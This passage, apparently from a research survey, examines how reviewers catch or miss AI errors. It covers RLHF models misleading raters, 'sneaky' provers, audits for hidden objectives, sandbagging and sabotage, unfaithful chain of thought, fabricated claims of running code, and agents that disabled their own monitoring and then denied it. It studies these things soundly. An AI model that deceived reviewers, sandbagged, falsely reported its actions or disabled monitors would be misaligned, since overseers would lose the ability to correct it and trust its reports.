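They then fixed one of the three setups, the passages with the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the model reason before it answered. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment accuracy had gone from about 52% to about 50%, no better than guessing between two options.

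In another test, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and instructions but removed the full stories again. Accuracy stayed near chance, as they expected, but no longer fell as the reward rose. They attribute the original pattern entirely to the missing text, yet this result suggests that the older model or its instructions also contributed, which makes the original result look fragile. They didn't test those two separately, partly because each run took about three days on eight expensive processors.

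### The reply, and what reviewers still approved

The original team replied that the flaws in the reward models were deliberate, meant to simulate supervision by people who don't have time to check every answer against a long article. They hadn't instructed the models to deceive or rewarded deception itself, so they still consider the misleading behaviour unintended. They also argued that shortened inputs are common in widely used training software, and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts.

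The argument about flawed supervision has some force, but the reward model was at a much greater disadvantage than a hurried reader. The reviewers in the experiment had the passage and three minutes to search it. The team pointed out that judges of similar arguments in an earlier debate experiment hadn't seen the whole story either, but those judges had a tool that marked genuine quotations, so an invented one would have stood out. As Chandna and colleagues also note, the paper describes its training as standard and doesn't mention the missing stories.

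The experiment is therefore poor evidence that standard RLHF makes models mislead people, and the increase of 24 percentage points isn't a sound estimate for commercial models. But the measurements of the reviewers are still valid. When a model had been trained with rewards for plausible arguments and no check on their truth, people with the passage in front of them approved about two-thirds of its wrong answers. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, so they have no competing measurement.

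Their results with the repaired training don't show how catch rates change either. Accuracy can rise while the catch rate falls, as in the example at the start of this section. After the repaired training, 28% of the answers were still wrong, and those errors might have been easier or harder to catch than the untrained model's. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and add that this has already happened in commercial products trained on users' feedback rather than paid reviewers' ratings.

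The disputed setup also resembles some real situations, in which raters lack the expertise to check a claim or never see the log that contains the evidence. A reward model trained on their ratings can't learn to check the claim either. Training on approval should therefore remove surface errors first, so that expertise errors and hidden errors make up a growing share of those left, though no one in this dispute measured that directly. Giving raters better evidence reduces the problem. For example, OpenAI gave CriticGPT's raters a description of each planted bug.

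### Training for solutions that people can check

Rewarding a model only for correct answers avoids rewarding persuasion, but it can still make errors harder to catch. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems, rewarding only the right final answer. Its accuracy rose, but it began to solve each problem in several ways at once, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds per solution judged them more slowly and less accurately. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary of the research, reports that these people's mistakes nearly doubled. Something similar happened when Wen and colleagues trained a model on true correctness for the passages. Its explanations were generally unconvincing,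 and reviewers often answered "unsure".

To remedy this, Kirchner and colleagues rewarded solutions that a much weaker model could check. In their prover-verifier game, a large model (the prover) writes solutions and a small one (the verifier) scores how likely each is to be right. The prover earns a reward for solutions that the verifier scores highly, but they must be correct when it plays a "helpful" role and wrong when it plays a "sneaky" one. After each round, the researchers train a new verifier on solutions from all the earlier rounds, with the right answers supplied, so a trick that fooled the last verifier is less likely to work on the next one.

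The aim is a verifier that is both complete and sound. Completeness means that the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution, even from a prover trained to fool it. A verifier with both properties would have a catch rate of 100% and no false alarms. Kirchner and colleagues prove that an idealised game, in which the verifier moves first and the provers adapt to it, reaches a stable outcome exactly when both properties hold, but real models only approximate this.

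To see whether people benefited too, the researchers collected 15,983 verdicts from 75 people on solutions from different stages of training. Each person saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so approving everything would have scored 50%. As training progressed, people judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the untrained model's, and it solved many more problems. This is encouraging because the training never used people's opinions, yet making solutions easier for a small model to check also made them easier for hurried people to check.

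The sneaky prover's errors, by contrast, became harder to catch. In an example from OpenAI's summary, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. An early sneaky solution correctly made Shawna 9 but then claimed that 5 × 9 = 36, which anyone checking the arithmetic would catch. A later one multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, making Shawna 15 and her father 75. Its arithmetic is correct, so a reviewer has to go back to the question to find the mistake.

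Reviewers got worse at judging the sneaky solutions over the rounds, but this result comes from a weaker pilot study. Its ten reviewers saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected their verdicts.

### Convincing the verifier is not enough

Kirchner and colleagues also tried a version closer to ordinary RLHF, in which the prover had no assigned role and was rewarded only for convincing the verifier. They continued each round until fewer than 20% of the prover's solutions were correct. The verifier still gave high scores at that point, so its approval was almost useless as a sign of correctness. Retraining the verifier after each round generally lengthened the time the prover took to reach this point, and with some larger verifiers the prover eventually failed to reach it during the whole training run. However, people did not get significantly better at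 judging the solutions. That test was part of the same flawed pilot, so it may have missed a real benefit.

The gap between the two models also mattered. The game worked when the verifier had roughly a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's computing power in training. When it had only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced poor solutions, possibly because a verifier that weak can't check the work at all. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool, perhaps because the prover could predict its mistakes. Different training settings might have fixed either problem, but the failure with the weakest verifier is a warning for reviewers who know far less than the model they check.

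The method has only limited relevance so far to errors that reviewers miss because they lack expertise. The reviewers could all do school mathematics, and only the 45-second limit made the task hard. The training also needs problems with known answers, which are scarce in the areas where reviewers most need help. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained on such problems would also write checkable solutions to other kinds of problems, but they tested only one set.

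The game produced checkable solutions, but it improved accuracy only about half as much as rewarding correct answers alone, a loss that the researchers call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, try to avoid this loss by splitting the work between two models. A solver learns only to get the right answer, and a translator then rewrites its solution so that a small verifier can check it, keeping the same answer. The translator loses reward if it makes a wrong answer look convincing.

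The solver answered 57.0% of school mathematics problems correctly, and 56.9% of the translated solutions were correct. A model trained with a version of the original game answered 22.3% correctly. The translations became shorter and better structured over the rounds. However, Kim and Lee used small, old models and didn't test whether people could judge the translations more accurately.

Even a perfect translation would only help reviewers check the answer. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish a solution that people can check from a true account of how the model reached it, and the translator has to provide only the first. Translation might therefore make some expertise errors easier to see, but not hidden errors such as the invented second run in the drug study.

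## Experiments that change what the reviewer can see

Even an expert who sees only an output can't tell a wrong output from a right one that looks the same. Researchers can test how much this matters by keeping the error fixed and changing what reviewers may inspect. The usual method is a blind audit, in which one group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour and auditors try to find it without being told what the behaviour is. Most of these auditors are AI researchers or AI agents, so their results are a rough upper limit on what less expert reviewers would find with the same access.

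### One hidden objective, four teams

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) trained a model to write whatever reward models would score highly, and to keep this aim secret. According to *Diff Mining* (2026), the training gave the model 52 false beliefs about what raises these scores. One was that recipes score higher when they include chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. Further training then taught the model to hide these beliefs. Anyone would find chocolate in a fish stew odd, but they would see only a bad recipe and not the model's aim.

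Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* reports that three teams could inspect the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and a sample of its training data. All three found the objective. Their methods included searching the training data, trying unusual prompts, and using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and did not find the objective despite extensive efforts.

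Four teams are too few to show that access determined which teams succeeded. If access didn't matter and one team was going to fail anyway, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team with the least access. The successful teams also had both the weights and the data, so the result doesn't show how much each helped. The training data may have made the task fairly easy, because it included documents that described the false beliefs, and a layperson could have read those too. If a model picked up an objective by accident, its training data probably wouldn't include such a description.

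### Repeating the audit with AI agents

People can't play the same game twice once they know the answer, and teams differ in skill. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* avoided both problems by having an AI agent attempt the audit many times from the same starting point. The agent could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which analyse a model's internal activity. It found the objective in only 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on an early hypothesis. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Searching the training data and using interpretability tools were key to success, as they may have been for the human teams. However, Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agent, so these rates may overstate how well it would do on other models.

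A larger test had different results on which kind of access is most useful. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and an investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in everyday replies. The agent identified an attachment to animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but a habit of deferring to users in only 17. Tools that used a second model to generate many varied prompts raised the overall success rate to 52–58%. Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity helped less. They raised the success rate from 40% to 47% on average on the models easiest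 to audit, and often did not help on harder ones.

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that internal access helped auditors extract a model's secret, but that the best prompting methods helped more. One reason is that a model can refuse a direct question without activating the secret internally, so tools that inspect its internals have nothing to find.

These results are consistent with the theoretical limit, because someone who sends hundreds of prompts sees far more than someone who reads one report. If a behaviour affects many replies, more conversation can make up for a lack of internal access. But no amount of conversation can establish whether a single past event, such as the second run in the drug study, happened.

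*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) compares three tasks, using small neural networks as the auditors. More queries and a larger auditor helped more than internal access did in estimating how differently a model treats two groups of people on average. Internal access was decisive in detecting whether a developer had reported the model's real response to a query or its response to a different one. For detecting lies by language models, moving from outputs to internal activity gave most of the benefit, and further access didn't always help with unfamiliar kinds of lies.

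### Audits that include innocent models

Every model in *AuditBench* had something to find, so being too suspicious couldn't hurt an auditor's results. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) also measured false alarms. The researchers prepared five models, two that sandbagged (hid an ability during a test) and three that didn't, and gave some of them odd but harmless habits, such as using too many double negatives.

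A team of three or four people spent up to 160 working hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and running detectors on the models' internal activity. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the sandbagging models and flagging all three innocent ones, partly because the harmless habits looked suspicious. With up to 80 more hours and permission to train the models further, they found the model they had missed but still classified only two correctly, when tossing a coin would have got two or three right.

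Training the two sandbagging models on a single worked example of a test question restored their full performance, which conversation hadn't revealed. The same training sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. A developer who only wants a model's best performance can still use this method, but an auditor deciding whether to accuse a model of sandbagging can't rely on it.

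AI auditors raise false alarms too. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an AI auditor read 50 answers from an ordinary Llama model with no planted goal. Under two sets of instructions to the model, the auditor correctly concluded in about half of its attempts that the model had no hidden goal. When the instructions forbade the model to deny having goals, the auditor reached that conclusion in only 8% of attempts. It typically reported a goal of maximising user engagement, which someone could plausibly attribute to almost any chatbot.

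Another audit, reported in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), went much better. Anthropic researchers trained three models to sabotage the company's work and included two benign ones. An AI agent tested each model in about 2,100 conversations. A researcher who audits models before real releases then had two hours to study the results, and correctly identified which of the five were saboteurs.

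The agent's overall reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had almost always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations, but it lost this evidence when it summarised thousands of them. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. In one conversation, a model had to repair a safety monitor that kept running out of memory. It made the functions that load the monitor's warning patterns return nothing, then reported that it had "simplified the risk detector" and that the service was fixed. Someone who read only that message would probably have approved the repair, but the edits show that the monitor no longer detects anything.

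This was an easier test than the sandbagging one, because Treutlein and colleagues hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. The innocent models also misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models, which made the agent's averages less useful than usual. Even so, a reviewer who had access to every conversation but relied on the agent's summary would have missed two of the three saboteurs.

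### Planted objectives and natural ones

A planted objective can be easier or harder to find than a natural one, depending on how the researchers planted it. Sheshadri and colleagues trained half of their models on documents that describe the hidden behaviour and half on conversations that demonstrate it. With the best tool, the agent succeeded on 83–87% of attempts with models trained on documents, but the same tool helped much less with those trained on conversations. Interpretability tools also worked best on models trained on documents, so the planting method affects the comparison between kinds of access as well as the overall success rate.

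Taylor and colleagues point out that their sandbagging models may have been unusually hard to detect, because the models were directly trained to sandbag and so produced no written reasoning about a plan, which auditors could otherwise have read. They may also have been unusually easy to restore to full performance. A model that sandbags for reasons of its own might differ in both respects.

Researchers can also study behaviours that models already have instead of planting them. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had AI agents look for unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations, change one thing in the prompt, and generate 30 new responses to see whether the behaviour changed. In one case, a model kept making the same coding error, apparently because a function's inputs had misleading names.

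The researchers then asked other AI agents to predict the results of these experiments. Agents that could also use tools for reading the model's internal activity did no better than agents that read only the conversation. The tools usually detected both the misleading name and the error, but these were already visible in the conversation, and the tools almost never indicated that the name had caused the error. Most of the behaviours were simple, so the tools may be more useful for detecting something like deliberate concealment. But rerunning the model with an edited prompt gave better evidence of what caused an ordinary mistake than reading its internal activity did.

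### Does the written reasoning name what drove the answer?

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If it names what influenced the answer, reviewers can identify those influences without special tools. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions and checking whether the reasoning mentioned the hints that changed a model's answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that influenced it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Models that had learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

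Young repeated the test on 12 models with public weights. Each answered 498 questions, first without a hint and then with hints pointing to a wrong option. When a model switched to that option, an AI judge checked whether the model's reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint.

| Hint pointing to a wrong answer | Cases in which the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
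| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

The models acknowledged 70% of the hints that influenced them, but individual models ranged from 40% to 90%. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 75%, almost twice the rate that Chen and colleagues had found. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. A second scoring method raised the overall figure to 83%, so the measured rate depends on the scoring method as well as the model.

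Readers who see only the final answer learn much less. In a rougher comparison based on keywords, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. A final answer may omit the hint just because it is short, so the gap doesn't prove that models suppress the information on purpose. The omission still matters for review, because a layperson who reads in the reasoning that the model copied an answer key knows to distrust the answer, even on a quantum chemistry question they couldn't judge from a confident final answer alone.

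Like planted errors, planted hints may not resemble what happens in ordinary use. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tests for the problem without hints, partly by asking the same question in both directions. If a model answers that one river is longer than another, then answers that the second is longer when the question is reversed, and gives a plausible argument each time, at least one argument isn't the real reason for its answer. Models trained to reason at length gave such arguments less often, but still gave some.

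Another approach puts the influence into the reasoning itself. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted sentences telling a model, for example, to leave out Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name, then checked whether the model would admit that this had shaped its answer. The inserted sentences did shape the answers, but the models didn't admit it.

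Hint tests may also be going out of date. Anthropic has written that its recent models rarely use the hints, which leaves too few cases to score. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* quotes these statements but disputes that the tests have stopped working.

### Claims about actions that never happened

A model's account of its own actions may have no basis at all, unlike its reasoning, which is at least a record of something. In April 2025 the research organisation Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model often claimed to have run code when it had no tool to do so. In one conversation it claimed to have used a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT and copied the results into its answer. When users challenged such claims, it often defended them with more fabrications.

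Anyone who knows that a chatbot doesn't own a laptop could have doubted the MacBook claim. Readers could also test some results themselves. If a model claims to have checked that a number is prime, free software can quickly confirm or refute the result, and a wrong result casts doubt on the claimed check too. But if the model said only that it had run a short script, and the result was correct, the claim would read exactly like a true report from a version that could run code. Only a log or a list of the model's tools could refute it. Asking the model again is a poor substitute, since the follow-up answers came from the same source as the false claim.

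### Training models to report their own faults

In December 2025 OpenAI published a method called confessions for getting better answers to such questions. After answering, the model writes a second text that lists what the answer should have achieved, whether it did, and any doubts. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that training rewards this text only for honesty. The model keeps whatever reward its original answer earned, even if it confesses to cheating.

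They illustrate the incentive with a hard programming task on which an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a trick has a 50% chance, so the trick earns more. A false confession might also fool the judge half the time. But the model can easily show how the trick worked, and the judge, as with a critique, only has to confirm the fault. If the judge accepts an honest confession more than half the time, confessing honestly earns more than lying.

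In one experiment, the model had to write sentences with exact numbers of words, and a weaker model that was bad at counting judged both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to fool the judge by putting the required number after each sentence, whatever the real count. The judge got worse at noticing bad answers during training, yet the confessions became almost 100% accurate. A patient reader could have counted the words, so in this case the confessions only saved effort.

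For other faults the results are more mixed. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* reports that a version of GPT-5 trained this way confessed at least half the time in 11 of 12 tests of bad behaviour. In five tests of hallucination (stating invented facts), the results were:

| | Confessed | Didn't confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Didn't hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

The model therefore confessed to about 93% of its hallucinations, but the published shares leave out about 5% of cases, which could lower that figure to 84%. It also confessed to a hallucination in about 21% of the cases without one. These tests often provoked hallucinations. If only 5% of answers contained one and both rates stayed the same, about four in five confessions would be false.

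A model can't confess to a mistake it doesn't recognise. Barak and colleagues found that the model was less likely to confess honestly when it had failed through confusion rather than on purpose. Confessions should therefore help least with expertise errors that come from the model's own false beliefs, and more with some hidden errors, such as an invented second run. A confession may also reveal what the model did but not why. In a test where a high score would have prevented the model's release, the trained model often admitted giving wrong answers but didn't explain that it had done so to avoid blocking its release.

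Even an honest model may be unable to report accurately what drove its answer. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to predict whether a change to the prompt would alter their own behaviour. Both became much better at predicting whether removing a hint would change their answer, although their training included no hints.

Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026), in *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, trained agents to send a report as soon as they secretly misbehaved. Across 15 test settings, the share of runs in which GPT-4.1 successfully misbehaved and went undetected fell from 56% to 6%. It fell from 41% to 9% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 33% to 14% for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. The agents sent almost no false reports. In most of the tests the agents were instructed to misbehave, but the reporting carried over to some situations without such instructions.

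Lee and colleagues also compared the reports with a separate monitoring model that raised false alarms on 5% of honest runs. The monitor missed 38–46% of the misbehaviour that the agents reported. Self-reports tended to do better where each action looked normal on its own, as when an agent kept choosing expensive flights. The monitor did as well or better where a single action revealed the misbehaviour, such as downloading malicious software.

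All these reports come from the system under review, and training can remove the habit of confessing as well as create it. The models that Sheshadri and colleagues prepared often admitted their hidden behaviour when asked directly, until further training made this much rarer. So a reviewer can trust the absence of a confession only as far as they trust the model's training. A confession that names a specific act is easier to use, because the reviewer can check it against a record that the model doesn't control. If the model in the drug study admitted that it had run the analysis only once, a layperson who hadn't thought of the server's job record would know to check it.

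## Reports from use: court filings, papers, software and agents

In ordinary use, an AI error usually comes to light when one person misses it and someone else notices it later. For example, a lawyer files a document that relies on an invented ruling, and the judge can't find the ruling. Such cases show which errors people miss in real work, where a missed error has consequences, but they rarely show how many errors the same people caught.

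### Invented rulings in court filings

In a 2026 High Court dispute, a senior crown prosecutor in England cited a precedent that didn't exist. The Guardian understood that the citation came from an AI answer generated during an internet search, according to the extract in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026). Two judges called the prosecutor's explanation unsatisfactory.

Anyone could have found this error by looking the case up in a legal database.

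Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court cases involving AI-invented material. It mostly covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on such material, so it leaves out fake citations that no court noticed. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) puts the total at 2,334 cases in late November 2026.

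That total can't be turned into a catch rate. Let N be the number of filings prepared with AI, p the share that contain an invented citation, c the share of those that the filer catches, and d the chance that a court notices one of the rest and writes about it. Then:

known cases = N × p × (1 − c) × d

Only the number of cases, 2,334, is known. That many could come from careful lawyers who file an enormous number of AI-assisted documents or from careless lawyers who file fewer.

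This also makes the trend hard to interpret. The database has 462 cases from the first quarter of 2026, 435 from the second and 376 from the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better models and tools, which would lower p. But filers may also have become more careful, or judges may have stopped remarking on a familiar problem.

Some of the decline may also disappear as Charlotin finds more cases. The quarterly figures now include about 944 cases from before 2026, but the database held about 712 in total at the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). He has therefore added roughly 230 older cases since then, and the counts for the latest quarters will probably grow in the same way.

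Other counts differ because they use different rules. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that journalists who searched published judgments found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), a barrister's list for the whole United Kingdom, had reached 100 cases, including suspected ones.

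### Why lawyers didn't look them up

Many of the people who file invented citations are representing themselves and have no legal training. But lawyers or prosecutors were responsible for 22 of 50 consecutive entries from January 2026 in Charlotin's database. Like the physicians who sent faulty drafts to patients, they had the knowledge to find the errors.

Some filers trusted the source where they found the citation. One of the 50 entries concerns a non-existent case cited in a filing against Google. The court accepted that the error came from relying on Bloomberg Law, a professional research service, and imposed no penalty. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research that found invented or false content in 17–33% of answers from specialist tools, even though these tools retrieve real legal documents before answering.

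Checking a single citation is quick, but a filing may contain dozens. Suppose one AI-supplied citation in 100 is invented. A document with 30 citations then has a 26% chance of containing at least one invented citation. If it contains exactly one, a lawyer who checks five citations has a one in six chance of finding it. Otherwise, the spot check finds no invented citations and makes the document look safer than it is.

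Inattention can't be the whole explanation, because some lawyers filed more errors after a warning. In June 2026 Masnick reported on the technology site Techdirt that lawyers for an American campaign group who had been caught citing fake cases filed a corrected document containing more of them. The developers in the code review experiments did better after a warning, but they had to look at the code again, whereas a lawyer can respond by asking the same tool for better citations.

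A correction can also hide the problem. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that quotations in his filing didn't exist. He removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the rulings. The rulings were real, so anyone who checked only that they existed would have approved the new version. The lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees to use AI.

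A false description of a real ruling often takes legal expertise to catch, because the reviewer has to read the ruling and understand what it decided. Of the 50 entries from January, 47 involve at least one invented ruling and 17 involve a misrepresented source. Invented rulings may be more common, but they are also much easier to prove, so misrepresented ones are probably undercounted. If better tools get rid of invented rulings first, a larger share of the remaining errors will take legal knowledge to catch.

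### Invented references in scientific papers

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four large online archives, so its findings don't depend on someone having complained. It found that references to works that don't exist rose sharply after language models came into wide use, and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 contained 146,932 of them.

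That would be about 1.3 in every 1,000 even if all 111 million references came from 2025. The audit also covers earlier years, so the true share for 2025 must be higher. Invented references were especially common in papers by small teams and early-career researchers.

The archives' moderators and journals' own checks caught only a fraction of the invented references, perhaps partly because these are spread thinly over many papers. The audited papers average 44 references, so checking each for two minutes would take a reviewer about an hour and a half per paper and usually find nothing. Reviewers are also there to judge the research, and many may assume the authors have read what they cite.

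Software can do this check with less work. Charlotin has built an automated reference checker, which found at least two invented or false citations in a filing that the court hadn't examined for them. It also flagged several possible misrepresentations, but a person would need to read the sources to confirm them.

### AI-written code under ordinary review

Reviewers can't look up in a database whether a program does what it should. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) that each developer completes. By the end of the study, AI had written about 90% of them.

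| | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share that a person commented on | 39% | 21% |
| Share that a person approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

The total number of pull requests roughly tripled, while the number of people reviewing them rose by only half. Given this total and the shares in the table, people commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before, and the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

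Despite this, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The fall would be hard to explain if reviewers had previously been stopping many obvious, serious errors and had now let them all through.

But the reversal rate is a poor measure of missed errors. An error leads to a reversal only if somebody notices it, traces it to a particular change, and decides that undoing the change is better than repairing it. Suppose 10 in every 100 changes contain an error that reviewers missed, and developers later notice four of these and undo two. If reviewers then become less careful and miss 15, but developers still notice four and undo two, the reversal rate stays at 2% even though missed errors have risen by half. Developers might well notice a smaller share of errors if they read less of the code.

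The measure also counts reversals developers make, not the share of AI-written changes that someone later undid. He and his colleagues add that rapid growth in new code dilutes the reversal rate, and that the rate doesn't capture defects, service failures or hard-to-maintain code.

Other figures from the company are harder to interpret. The researchers estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6-fold, compared with 2.1-fold for new features. The extra fixes might repair old faults or new ones in AI-written code. The researchers couldn't tell which, because they had no records from the company's bug-tracking system. They found no sign that developers were especially likely to submit a bug fix in the same project within two weeks of adding AI-written code, but they didn't know whether a fix concerned the same files.

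Other evidence about later defects is mixed. He and colleagues cite research in which developers rewrote agents' code more often than human code, and other studies in which AI coding tools made programs more complex. But in a controlled experiment, new developers had no extra difficulty taking over code written with AI help. He and colleagues also cite a study suggesting that AI tools reduce developers' understanding of their own code. If so, some developers are becoming worse at reviewing programs they would once have written themselves.

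### Who counts as a reviewer

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that more than half of the agent-written changes that open-source projects accepted in mid-2025 had received no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for changes written by people.

However, for 40.1% of the agents' changes, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had told the agent to write it. The comparable figure for human-written changes was 21.5%. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's work if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if they count as the author. Counting the developer as independent makes sense because they didn't write the code, but they also chose the task and may share the agent's misunderstanding of it.

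*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that reviewers now write about half as many comments per thousand lines of code as in early 2024, whether AI or a human wrote the code. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written changes received about 9% more human comments than similar changes by the same author in the same month. Reviewers have more code to read and seem to be giving all of it less attention, not just the AI-written code.

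None of these studies counts the errors that reviewers missed, so they don't show whether a less thorough review catches fewer expertise errors. The Chromium OS archive gives some reason to think so, because reviewers there found more security defects when they took longer.

### Actions that the output doesn't show

In one English criminal case, a police officer uploaded a transcript of interviews with a mother to Microsoft's Copilot. According to Bot Mutiny, he asked it for a victim's statement that would secure the highest sentence and make a judge weep. The Court of Appeal said that no police officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way. A judge who read only the statement might have found it unusually emotional, but grief could explain that, and the evidence of what the officer had asked for was in his instructions to Copilot.

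Agents can produce the same problem without being asked to. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one later denied it. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission. OpenAI suggested that the agents might only have been too persistent in finishing their work, but it had no satisfying explanation.

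The agent's false denial of something it had done resembles the false claims of having run code that Transluce found in o3. Weakened monitoring may also leave later reviewers with fewer records to check such a denial against.

The public learned of these cases because OpenAI described them in a blog post. Outsiders couldn't have found them by reading the agents' finished work, and they don't know how many other runs the company searched.

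Anthropic has published such a number for a different set of incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions when Anthropic's Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet.

Anthropic found three of the incidents by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed some transcripts in which the model had internet access. Staff discovered these transcripts in August, while gathering material for the evaluation group METR, and found a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million matches. This review found the same four incidents and no others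 as serious.

Finding all four incidents again is reassuring, but four is a small test. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and the searchers already knew what these four looked like. Dividing four by 481 million doesn't give a useful error rate either, because most of the transcripts came from settings where a break-in was never possible. No human reviewer could read that many transcripts, so the result also depends on how well Claude recognises misconduct by other versions of itself.

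### What outside evaluators get to see

Outside evaluators mostly review a company's account of its own monitoring. In October 2026 METR assessed Anthropic's claim that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developers don't want). *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) judged the claim probably right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm. The reviewers weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk.

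The reviewers read Anthropic's internal report, which included examples missing from the public version. Those examples led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, a conclusion that readers of the public version had no way to reach.

For METR's fairly brief review, Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on the internal report, so they would have missed anything that Anthropic's staff had overlooked or left out. Anthropic could also have blocked or redacted the review, although it removed nothing.

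Anthropic did redact material from a later assessment of how much AI was speeding up its research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the redactions covered most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and were meant to keep confidential information from helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence removed. But much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers who can't see it have to rely on METR's judgement about which one is right.
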